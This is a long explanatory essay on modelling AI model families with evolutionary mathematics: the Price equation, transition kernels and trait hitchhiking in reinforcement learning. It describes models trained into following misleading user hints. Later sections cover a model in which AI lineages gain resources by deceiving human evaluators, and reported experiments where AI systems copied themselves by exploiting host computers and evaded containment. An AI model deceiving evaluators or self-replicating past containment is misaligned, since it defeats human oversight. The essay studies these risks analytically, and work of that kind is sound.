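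If even one run per combination costs too much, the analyst can give each base model a random subset of the recipes. A random number generator has to choose the subsets before anyone looks at how the models behave. The estimate of each recipe's average effect is then still unbiased, although the analyst learns less about interactions. If each base model gets at least two recipes, the analyst can compare them within that model, which cancels out the differences between base models.

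Chance can still produce an awkward assignment, such as the strict recipe going only to Llama models. Fisher had the same problem with field layouts. Piepho retells a 1952 conversation in which the statistician L. J. Savage asked Fisher what he would do if a random draw produced a very regular pattern. Fisher said he thought he would draw again. Randomising separately within each model family avoids most of these cases without redrawing.

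### Fixed and random effects

The analyst also has to decide whether the results should apply beyond the models tested. If A and B are the only candidates, their effects are fixed, and seed noise is the only source of error. If they stand for a larger population of base models, their effects are random, and the analyst must allow for the recipe affecting a new base model differently.

Piepho quotes Fisher's explanation that farms differ but "we have no means of reproducing such different conditions at will", so an experimenter who wants to advise other farmers has to treat the variation between farms as error. Anyone with a base model's file can reproduce the model exactly, so it is reasonable to treat base models as fixed more often than farms, as long as the question concerns those particular models.

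Treating the base models as fixed or as a sample can change the conclusion. In the maths example above, the recipe's effects on harmful answers were +1.8, +1.8, −18.6 and +0.2 points. If the four models are fixed, the average effect of −3.7 points is exact for them, apart from noise in the runs. If they are a sample, the average has a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95 per cent interval from −19.5 to +12.2, so we can't tell from four models whether maths training makes models in general safer or less safe.

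Piepho's formula for variety trials shows how to spend a budget when the effects are random. With base models in place of farms and seeds in place of repeated plots, the variance of the difference between two recipes' averages is

2(σ²_I/m + σ²_S/(mn))

Here σ²_I is the variance of the interaction, σ²_S is the variance between seeds, m is the number of base models and n is the number of seeds for each. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 6 points, the seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the analyst can do 20 runs per recipe. Two base models with ten seeds each give a standard error of 6.1 points, and ten base models with two seeds each give 2.8. More seeds can't reduce the interaction term, so it is usually better to use the runs on extra base models.

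Breeders use the same quantities to calculate an H² that measures how reliably a trial ranks its varieties. Piepho writes it as the variance between varieties divided by that variance plus the error term, which is the expression in brackets above. If base models replace varieties and recipes replace farms, with a variance of 25 between base models, the H² is 0.55 for a trial with two recipes and two seeds, and 0.86 with ten recipes. The base models are the same in both trials, so this H² reflects the quality of the trial as much as any property of the models.

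Treating base models as random effects assumes that future ones will come from the same population as those tested. Developers can easily break this assumption by changing how they pretrain. In the cross by Domingues and colleagues, the six older models had an average shift of 0.29. The two most recent, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had shifts of 0.079 and 0.001, so a forecast based on the older six would have been far too high for both.

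## Separating selection from transmission in one generation

In a cross, every base model has the same number of children, but outside experiments developers choose which models to build on, so some have hundreds of children and others have none. If a new generation refuses less often than the previous one, developers may have built more often on models that already refused less, or fine-tuning may have made the children refuse less than their parents. The Price equation, which George Price developed in the early 1970s to describe evolution, divides the total change between these two causes.

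### Deriving the equation

Let z be a parent model's trait, w the number of its children, and δ its children's average trait minus its own. E(...) is the average over all parents, and w̄ and z̄ are the averages of w and z.

Each parent contributes w children, whose traits average z + δ. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of children gives the children's average:

E(w(z + δ))/w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

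The change in the mean, Δz̄, is this average minus z̄. Since E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the definition of the covariance of w and z, the result is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

The covariance part is the selection term, which equals the selection differential S in the breeder's equation. It is negative if models with low trait values tend to have more children. The other part, the transmission term, is the average change in the trait from parent to child. It is averaged over children, so a parent with three children counts three times.

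Suppose that three models have these refusal rates and children:

| Parent model | Refusal rate (z) | Children (w) | Change (δ) | Children's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lax | 0.3 | 3 | +0.2 | 0.5 |

The parents average 0.6 and the six children average 3.3/6 = 0.55, so the mean falls by 0.05. For the selection term, E(wz) is (0.9 + 1.2 + 0.9)/3 = 1.0 and w̄z̄ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The covariance is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and dividing it by w̄ = 2 gives −0.10. For the transmission term, three children are 0.1 below their parents and three are 0.2 above, an average change of +0.05. Developers' preference for the lax model lowered the mean by 0.10, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.05.

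### Why the equation holds for designed changes

The derivation of the Price equation doesn't depend on where δ comes from. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone and puts no limit on how offspring differ from parents. According to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012), it would hold even if someone assigned descendants to ancestors arbitrarily. It therefore applies to both a random mutation and a developer's recipe. The breeder's equation, however, fails when developers shift a trait on purpose.

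Designed change affects which term matters most. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains that faithful copying, fair segregation and undirected mutation usually keep the transmission term near zero in genetics, so biologists can usually infer selection when a population changes steadily in one direction. That inference fails for human culture because people reshape what they learn.

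Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the generation before, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one version, learners preferred simple songs and copied them without bias. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred the most elaborate singers but still forgot details. Songs became simpler along almost identical curves in all three versions, even the third. A steady fall in refusal across a model family likewise does not show that developers prefer lax models.

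The transmission term is near zero in genetics only if z is the genetic value. If z is the measured trait, part of it comes from the environment, and offspring do not inherit that part. Frank uses this to derive the breeder's equation from Price's equation. If z = g + ε, where g passes to the offspring and ε does not, the transmission term is −Cov(w, ε)/w̄ and the total change is Cov(w, g)/w̄, which equals h²S. Luck on a benchmark works like ε. Some models at the top of a leaderboard had lucky scores. If developers build on them, the children's scores fall back towards the parents' true level, and this fall counts as transmission even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

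The Price equation requires every child to have a parent. For a merged model, the analyst can divide the child among its parents in their merging proportions. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases where parenthood is a matter of degree. For models trained from scratch, Frank presents a version with an extra term. If a share p of the new generation has no parents, the change in the mean is (1 − p) times the ordinary Price result, plus p times the amount by which the newcomers' mean exceeds the old mean.

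Suppose developers also pretrain two new models, each with a refusal rate of 0.95. The new generation has eight members, so p is 0.25. The six descendants contribute 0.75 × (−0.05) = −0.0375 to the change in the mean, and the newcomers contribute 0.25 × 0.35 = +0.0875. The overall mean rises by 0.05, although the mean among the descendants fell.

### Another way to split the same change

The number of children, w, appears in both terms of the equation, so the transmission term also depends on which models were popular. An alternative form removes w from that term. If z′ = z + δ is the average trait of a parent's children, then

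Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(δ)

E(δ) is the transmission bias averaged equally over parents, regardless of how many children each has. In the constructed case, E(wz′) is 1.1 and w̄ times the average of z′ is 1.2, so the covariance term is −0.1/2 = −0.05. The three changes average zero, so in the alternative form the whole fall counts as selection and none of it as transmission.

Both forms are exact, and economists face the same ambiguity when they study wage gaps. Suppose one group earns more than another, partly because it has more education and partly because employers pay it more for the same education. The share of the gap that economists attribute to education depends on which group's pay scale they use to value the difference in education. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the wage calculation and the Price equation are the same algebra, the rule for the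 change in a product. The standard Price equation multiplies the shift in popularity by the parents' traits, and the alternative form multiplies it by the children's. Frank argues that the algebra has no causal meaning until someone decides what to hold fixed.

### When selection and transmission separate

Okasha and Otsuka make that decision by asking what would have happened without each cause. If fine-tuning had left every child identical to its parent, the six children would have averaged 0.5, and the mean would have fallen by 0.10 instead of 0.05. Fine-tuning therefore changed the mean by +0.05, the transmission term of the standard form. If each parent had instead had two children, with the same changes from fine-tuning, the children would have averaged 0.6 and the mean would not have moved. Unequal reproduction therefore changed the mean by −0.05, the covariance term of the alternative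 form.

| | Selection | Transmission | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Alternative form | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Difference that each cause made | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

The two differences add up to zero, but the mean fell by 0.05. A version of the equation with three terms explains the mismatch:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + Cov(w, δ)/w̄ + E(δ)

In the constructed case the terms are −0.10, +0.05 and 0. The middle term, Cov(w, δ), is nonzero only because the most popular model also received the largest upward change. Removing either selection or the changes in transmission would make it zero, so it counts towards both. The effects of selection and transmission add up to the total only if this term is zero. If developers had instead raised the middle model's children by 0.2 and lowered the others' by 0.1, the covariance would be zero, and both forms would give −0.10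 for selection and 0 for transmission.

Okasha and Otsuka think this condition may often hold in organisms, because mutation and chance differences among offspring usually have little to do with how many offspring a parent has. Genes that bias segregation in their own favour are an exception, since they often reduce their carriers' chances of survival.

Developers could easily break the condition. A popular model may attract companies with more data and computing power, and it has more ready-made tuning recipes, so developers may tune it more heavily than an obscure one. If heavy tuning erodes refusal by 0.3 and light tuning erodes it by 0.1, then w and δ have a negative covariance. This argument rests on assumptions about how developers work, and testing it would require comparing the changes in children of popular and unpopular parents. Heavier tuning breaks the condition only if it moves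 the trait further in one direction. If it only widens the scatter among children, the average change is the same for popular and unpopular parents.

Tuning towards a target breaks the condition even if developers use the same intensity for every parent. If δ = k(T − z), then Cov(w, δ) equals −k times Cov(w, z), so selection and transmission overlap whenever developers prefer strict or lax parents. Okasha and Otsuka reach the same conclusion with a causal model in which the two effects add up only if the parent–offspring slope is 1.

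The alternative form also needs a value of δ for models without children, which the standard form ignores because their w is zero. Price set this value to zero. Suppose that the three models have a fourth sibling that also refuses at a rate of 0.6 but has no children. With Price's convention, the selection term is still −0.05 and the transmission bias is still 0. But suppose that nobody built on the fourth model because fine-tuning would have lowered its refusal rate by 0.4. The transmission bias is then −0.10 and the selection term is +0.05, because avoiding the model kept the mean higher than it would otherwise have been.

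For causal questions, Okasha and Otsuka prefer the change that a childless parent would have passed on, although nobody can observe it. The analyst can estimate transmission from the parents that have children, which is reasonable if the childless ones are similar. Frank's 2012 article gives a reason not to rely on the alternative form alone. If sick animals never reproduce but would have had abnormal offspring, E(δ) includes a bias that no actual offspring inherited.

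### What a causal model adds

Even cleanly separating selection from transmission does not explain why some parents had more children. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, describe birds that lay early in the season and raise more young. Laying date is heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts that the population will lay earlier each generation. Often it does not, because birds in good physical condition both lay earlier and raise more young, and laying early does not itself produce the extra young. Similarly, a model that rarely refuses requests may have more children because developers like the code it writes. The selection term for refusal would then be negative, but making the model refuse even less would not give it more children.

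Parents can also pass on what they have learned. Edelaar and colleagues imagine a new kind of prey that each animal learns to eat on its own with probability *b*. If animals can learn only this way, the share that eat the prey stays at *b* in every generation. If young animals can also learn from a parent with probability *m*, the share in the next generation is *b* + *b*(*m* − *mb*). With *b* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.5, it rises from 40 to 52 per cent without any selection. In the alternative form, the rise appears in E(δ). The equation alone cannot distinguish this rise from one caused by a recipe that every developer applied separately, so the analyst needs to know whether the children inherited the habit through their weights.

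A causal model states which variables affect which and what stays the same when one of them changes. In Okasha and Otsuka's basic model, a parent's trait affects both its number of children and its children's traits, and all other influences on the two are independent. The change in the mean trait is then the selection differential times the parent–offspring slope, plus the transmission bias. In the constructed case, the selection differential is −0.10, the slope is 0.5 and the transmission bias is 0, so the mean changes by −0.10 × 0.5 + 0 = −0.05. Because the selection differential and the slope are multiplied, the fall can't be divided into a share caused by each.

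If a hidden factor affects both popularity and tuning, the result needs another term. In the earlier example, where the model with the permissive licence had nine of the ten children, the standard form assigns the whole 9-point fall to transmission, while the alternative form assigns −4 to selection and −5 to transmission. Both are arithmetically correct, but neither shows that the licence was responsible.

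Okasha and Otsuka's reasoning also assumes that the number of children does not itself affect δ. This is realistic for organisms but doubtful for AI models. Once a model has many children, developers share recipes and tools for it, which could change how the next developer tunes it. Giving every parent the same number of children would then change δ, and the equation could not show how much of the fall was due to selection.

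The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared the Price equation to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team, which is always true but does not help anyone win. Gardner replies that the remark is crucial for someone who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation similarly defines selection without predicting it. For a model family, the equation can help investigators find the cause of a change. If refusal has fallen mostly through transmission, safer fine-tuning methods would address the cause, but they would do little if developers had moved to laxer parents. Forecasting requires further assumptions about how w and δ will behave in the next generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) supplies such assumptions for a model of many generations.

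### Trait hitchhiking in reinforcement learning

The equation can also describe change within a single training run. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many prompts, a program rewards the good answers, and each update to the weights makes rewarded answers more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats the possible answers to a set of prompts as the population, instead of a family of models. An answer's reproductive success ω is its probability after an update divided by its probability before, so an answer whose probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent has an ω of 1.5.

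The trait s is a score for each answer, such as 1 if the answer follows a misleading hint and 0 if it does not. The same text gets the same score before and after the update, so δ is zero and the transmission term disappears. Since ω averages 1, the change in the average score T is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training makes it more or less common anyway. They compare this to Dmitry Belyaev's silver fox experiment, which began in 1959. He bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

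In the main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers ran each condition with three seeds, for 100 updates per seed. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each question eight times.

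The test of how far the model followed wrong hints used 512 fixed questions, each given with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint named it, minus how often it chose that answer when the hint named another. It is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were correct 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints, the effect was near zero at the end of training. For the Price estimate, the researchers sampled answers from the model before each of the 100 updates, calculated how much more or less likely the update made them, and summed the covariances across updates. This total differed from the change measured directly from separate answers by less than 0.033 in every condition,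 averaged over the three seeds.

This agreement shows that 1,024 sampled answers per update for each set of hints are enough to estimate the covariance. It does not test an empirical theory, because the covariance equals the change in the average score by definition when δ is zero.

The result also depends on what counts as a hitchhiker. Guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so copying a hint that is correct half the time earns more reward. Following hints was probably a cause of reward during training, whereas floppy ears did not make Belyaev's foxes tamer. The covariance looks the same in both cases, which is why Okasha and Otsuka warn against reading causes from the equation. The distinction affects how the problem can be fixed. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, but in this experiment making the hints no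 better than chance also prevented the trait.

The transmission term returns when the trait is internal to the model. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on school maths problems and tracked 15 features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity. When training could alter the layers that produce a feature, the same text could activate it more or less strongly after an update. For one feature, selection raised the average by about 0.10 over the first three updates, while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. Measuring only the net fall of 0.05 would have missed that training favoured answers with more of the feature. The original estimates for these updates relied heavily on a few answers, with an effective sample of 6 to 12 out of 512, but fresh samples confirmed the direction of both effects in all three runs.

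Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting. It needs the updated model, so it cannot predict what the next update will do. They tested it only on small models and simple maths tasks, and larger models may respond to hints differently.

The experiment connects to the equation for model families, though it cannot show which models developers will choose as parents. If a developer makes a child model by reinforcement learning, the change in its refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts is the sum of the output-level covariances over the training run. Transmission between models then results from selection among answers. To trace a particular δ to its causes in this way, an analyst would need copies of the model saved throughout training. Soubki and colleagues kept 101 copies per run in the hint experiment, but companies rarely publish more than the final one.

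## Modelling many generations of designed change

To forecast with the Price equation, an analyst needs to know how the number of children will vary with the trait in the next generation, and the average refusal rate doesn't contain that information.

Suppose every model in one population refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests, while in another, half the models refuse 90 per cent and half refuse 30. Both populations average 60. In both, developers make one exact copy of each model at 90, two of each model at 30, and on average one and a half of each model at 60. The first population stays at 60. In the second, the models at 30 supply two thirds of the next generation, so the average falls to 50, then 42, then 37. A forecast that repeated the first fall of 10 points would put the average at 20 after four generations, although no model refuses less than 30 per cent.

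Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, point out that the Price equation cannot be iterated because it follows only the mean, while later generations depend on the whole distribution of variants.

### The transition kernel

To follow the whole distribution, an analyst needs to know how many children each type of parent has and how likely those children are to be of each type. The second set of numbers is the transition kernel. Let Q_nm be the probability that a child of a type *m* parent is of type *n*, let f_m be the number of children of each type *m* parent, and let y_m be the number of such parents. The next generation then contains

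y′_n = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m

models of type *n*. Suppose that strict models refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests and have one child each, which is strict with probability 0.9. Lax models refuse 30 per cent and have two children each, and each child is strict with probability 0.3. Starting from 100 strict models, the expected numbers are:

| Generation | Strict models | Lax models | Average refusal rate |
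|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 84 |
| 2 | 87 | 23 | 77 |
| 3 | 92 | 41 | 72 |

Whatever the starting mixture, half the models end up strict and the average settles at 60 per cent. Developers' preference for lax parents lowers the average, while their recipes raise it, because lax parents produce strict children more often than strict parents produce lax ones.

A kernel can describe directed changes as easily as undirected ones, and it can let the change depend on the parent. However, the analyst has to replace the kernel whenever developers adopt a new training recipe.

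The kernel can matter more than the number of children. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris gives a biological case with blind mutation in which organisms on a fitness peak (a region of genotypes with many offspring) have mutant offspring that fall off it. For two traits, the population's long-run growth factor is

peak height × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

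where ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. A peak of height 2 with ν = 1 gives a growth factor of 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide, so that ν = 0.01, gives 0.90, and the population on the lower peak wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

### When directed variation beats blind variation

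Rivoire and Leibler ask which kernels natural selection itself would favour. They define the genotype as whatever passes to the next generation and the phenotype as whatever determines survival and reproduction, regardless of the material that carries either one. Let γ be the inherited value and φ the trait. In each generation some trait value x is best, and an individual has fewer offspring the farther φ is from x. Their general model is

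φ = θγ + ρy + noise

γ′ = λγ + κz + ωφ + noise

where γ′ is the value passed to the offspring, and y and z are imperfect signals about x. The other Greek letters are weights. If κ and ω are zero, new heritable variation is blind. With a positive κ, information from the environment changes what the offspring inherit, and with a positive ω, parents pass on traits they have acquired.

In the simplest version, φ equals γ and only the blind noise remains. On a scale where the width of selection is 1, the population's mean moves a fraction V/(1 + V) of the way to the best value in each generation, where V is the variance of the trait. Selection also reduces the variance from V to V/(1 + V), before new variation adds to it. If V starts at 1 and no new variance is added, a quarter of the original distance remains after three generations. If each generation adds new variance of 0.5, V stays at 1 and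 only an eighth remains. Rivoire and Leibler call V/(1 + V) the heritability, but a geneticist would calculate an h² of 1, because offspring in this version inherit their parent's whole trait apart from blind changes.

The long-term growth rate used to compare kernels is the average logarithm of the population's growth factor in each generation. A population that doubles in one generation and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the next has a mean growth factor of 1.2, but ends up a fifth smaller. Of two growing populations, the one with the higher long-term rate eventually outnumbers the other by any given margin.

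The best kernel depends on how strongly the best trait value is correlated from one generation to the next. At a correlation of 0.8, blind heritable variation helps once the variance of the best value exceeds 0.22 on the same scale. At a correlation of 0.2 it never helps, but variation that offspring do not inherit does once the variance exceeds 1. Below these thresholds, the population does best with no variation at all.

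Rivoire and Leibler then gave two populations the same signal about the environment. One used it to adjust the traits of living individuals, and the other used it to adjust what offspring inherit. The second did better when successive environments were strongly correlated, for every combination of noise levels they tried. Developers face a similar choice between a system prompt, which child models usually don't inherit, and fine-tuning, which they do. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning is better for adapting to needs that change slowly.

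The gain over blind variation has an exact size in one extreme case, where only a single trait value survives in each generation. Let a be the correlation between successive environments, s² the variance of the environment's unpredictable changes and e² the variance of the error in the signal. The best rule for a new individual is then

γ′ = (a e² γ + s² y) / (e² + s²) + noise

Engineers use the same weighting in the Kalman filter, which guides aircraft by combining the last known position with new sensor readings. With a = 0.9, s² = 1 and a poor signal (e² = 4), the weights are 0.72 on the inherited value and 0.2 on the signal. With a good signal (e² = 0.25), they are 0.18 and 0.8. Compared with the best blind strategy, the signal multiplies growth in every generation by √(1 + s²/e²), or 1.12 for the poor signal and 2.24 for the good one.

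These gains would be smaller if the machinery for collecting the signal slowed growth, and an 11 per cent cut in growth would make the poor signal worthless. Rivoire and Leibler leave out such effects, and say this prevents a meaningful comparison between selection and direct instruction by the environment. They also assume that the environment changes independently of the population. That is doubtful for AI models, because what users want from the next model depends partly on what the current ones can do.

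### Programs that design their successors

Harris drops the assumption that a lineage moves within a fixed set of types. The number of different programs that could fit in a one-terabyte file has more than two trillion digits, and a self-designing AI could differ greatly from its parent after one generation. Harris therefore places the programs on an infinite tree, in which a program can have many possible successors but its lineage never returns to an earlier design.

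The programs now determine the kernel Q, since each one produces its successors mechanically. People control the fitness f_n, the amount of computing resources they give to the descendants of program *n*, so they can choose only which of the proposed successors to run. Developers of present model families control both Q and f_n, because they choose the recipes as well as the parents. Harris's model therefore describes a further stage of automation.

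In each generation the total population grows by a factor equal to its mean fitness. The same holds within the descendants of one program. If Z_n(s) is the size of program *n*'s lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the lineage exponent is

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

The exponent is the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average fitness. If that average alternates between 1 and 4 forever, the exponent is 2. A program's immediate success matters much less than its lineage's long-term growth. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's lineage is larger, by 4 to 3, and it keeps doubling.

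A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

None of this guarantees that fitness rises. Harris's counterexample is a tree with a single line, in which every program has exactly one possible successor. The fitnesses along the line can be any numbers, for example 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, falling towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this decline because each generation contains only one program.

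Suppose instead that every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, for instance by proposing a copy. Harris proves that the geometric mean of fitness is then at least ηf*, where f* is the highest fitness the lineage can reach or approach. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, this lower bound is only 0.2. A copy behaves like the original, so nine tenths of its own children can be worse, and this loss recurs in every generation.

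Convergence to the maximum requires a stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking. With probability at least η, every program must produce a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever makes further locked copies. Fitness must also have an upper limit. The proof compares two groups:

- Choose a threshold *a* slightly below f*, but above (1 − η)f*. The first group contains all the locked copies with fitness above *a*, and once such a line exists it grows by more than a factor of *a* in every generation.
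- The second group contains everything else. Its less fit members multiply by at most *a*. Its unlocked members with fitness above *a* lose at least a share η of their children to the first group, so within the second group they multiply by at most (1 − η)f*, which is also below *a*.

The first group therefore takes over. This holds for any threshold close to f*, so the average fitness converges to f*, though convergence can be slow. With f* = 2, a threshold of 1.9 and a locked line of fitness 1.95, the guaranteed advantage grows only about 13-fold in 100 generations.

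A drawback of this result is that locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population, and they no longer design anything new. The proof also fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can then have so many children that they far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and a fixed share of those children can still have a fitness of zero.

### Deceiving the evaluators

High fitness is useful to people only if it goes with what they want. Harris models a case where it does not, by adding two contributions:

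fitness = capability + deception

The deception part of fitness is the extra computing resources that a program's lineage receives because it misleads human evaluators. Programs pass on capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under η-locking and with bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum. If capability can contribute at most 8 and deception at most 2, only a program with the maximum of both reaches the highest total fitness of 10. Honest programs shrink to a negligible share of the population, even those with a capability of 8.

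The conclusion assumes that deception increases a lineage's resources on average. If evaluators catch it often enough to reduce them, its contribution is negative and selection works against it. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests of performance instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, but programs could still score well on the tests without being useful.

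Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. It leaves out communication and coalitions between AI systems. Programs cannot change how they design successors in response to people or other programs. The tree also excludes merging and the reuse of older code, both common in current model families.

### Does designed evolution favour selfish systems?

In Harris's tree, selection still acts on inherited differences, but philosophers disagree about how much that implies. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, the variants differ in reproductive success, and offspring resemble their parents. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, so Hendrycks expected selfish and power-seeking AI.

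In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but reject the inference. They use philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which evolving populations differ by degrees along several dimensions. Typical Darwinian populations copy themselves accurately but imperfectly, change in small steps, and succeed because of their own features instead of luck. Marginal cases include computer viruses that copy themselves without varying, and empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

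Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is very different from typical natural selection in two ways. Developers borrow from one another's systems, which tangles the lines of descent, whereas in typical natural selection traits pass only from a few parents to their offspring. AI development is also directed, since designers make large changes with some idea of their effects.

Designers choose both which variants to create and which to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more. Even random variants would evolve towards whatever the selectors want, as dogs did when breeders removed the aggressive ones. They call this domestication, which they define by human control over reproduction. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because an army could breed AI systems for lethality. AI systems that direct their own evolution with foresight would not be subject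 to blind selection either. The danger Hendrycks describes would arise if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision.

This reassurance holds only while the selectors can see what they are selecting. In Harris's model, people control every decision about reproduction, so the population is fully domesticated, yet it still becomes as deceptive as possible. Replying to a similar objection, Boudry and Friederich argue that deception would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. In Harris's terms, they expect the contribution of deception to be negative.

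### Breeders and ecosystems

In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra without any human selection, as did parasites of those parasites.

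Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about where current development stands. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. The machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result, so the agents gradually improve their own ability to write code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes it as breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring. Boudry is right that people control fitness in this system.

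Open-weight models are a harder case. Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and modify them, so many users and competitors shape their fitness and no one controls it. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, where thousands of growers bred crops without a central plan. The comparison is fair as long as people make each copy on purpose. But the growers could not jointly forbid a variety, and a ban on a dangerous trait in open-weight models would also be hard to enforce.

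Müller and colleagues also object that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which affects how easily people can control it, unlike traits that animal breeders select for, such as coat colour. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program's skill gives it no influence over who copies it, so this is weak evidence about systems that can write and run code.

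Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by their visible traits for millennia, and that deception serves an interest only if it affects how often the deceiver is copied. Harris's deception term is such an effect, so the remaining dispute is whether it exists in practice.

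The two sides also treat inheritance differently. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that evolvable AI will inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for random mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to find and incorporate useful code, much as bacteria take up resistance genes from other lineages. They see designed changes and borrowed code as faster forms of heredity, whereas Boudry and Friederich think these features make the process less Darwinian and weaken natural selection's influence on it.

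Harris's definition is much narrower than either. It treats a trait as heritable only if every possible child of a program with the trait also has it. In the table of strict and lax models, strictness would not be heritable, because one in ten children of a strict parent is lax. Rivoire and Leibler's definition is the broadest, since it includes anything that passes to the next generation.

Both sides agree that people should prevent AI systems from replicating freely. Müller and colleagues warn that any containment short of perfect would select for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A kernel calculation gives a less severe condition. Suppose a self-copying system makes ten copies each round and defenders delete 95 per cent of them. On average 0.5 copies survive, and the line dies out. If a variant appears that loses only 85 per cent, 1.5 copies survive and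 its numbers grow 58-fold in ten rounds. Imperfect containment can therefore suffice if it keeps the average below one for every variant that appears before the line dies out. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but defenders can rely on that precedent only if new variants appear slowly enough for them to respond.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole system around a model. One candidate threshold would be the average number of unauthorised copies that survive each round, though regulators would also have to estimate how quickly that number could rise as the system changes.
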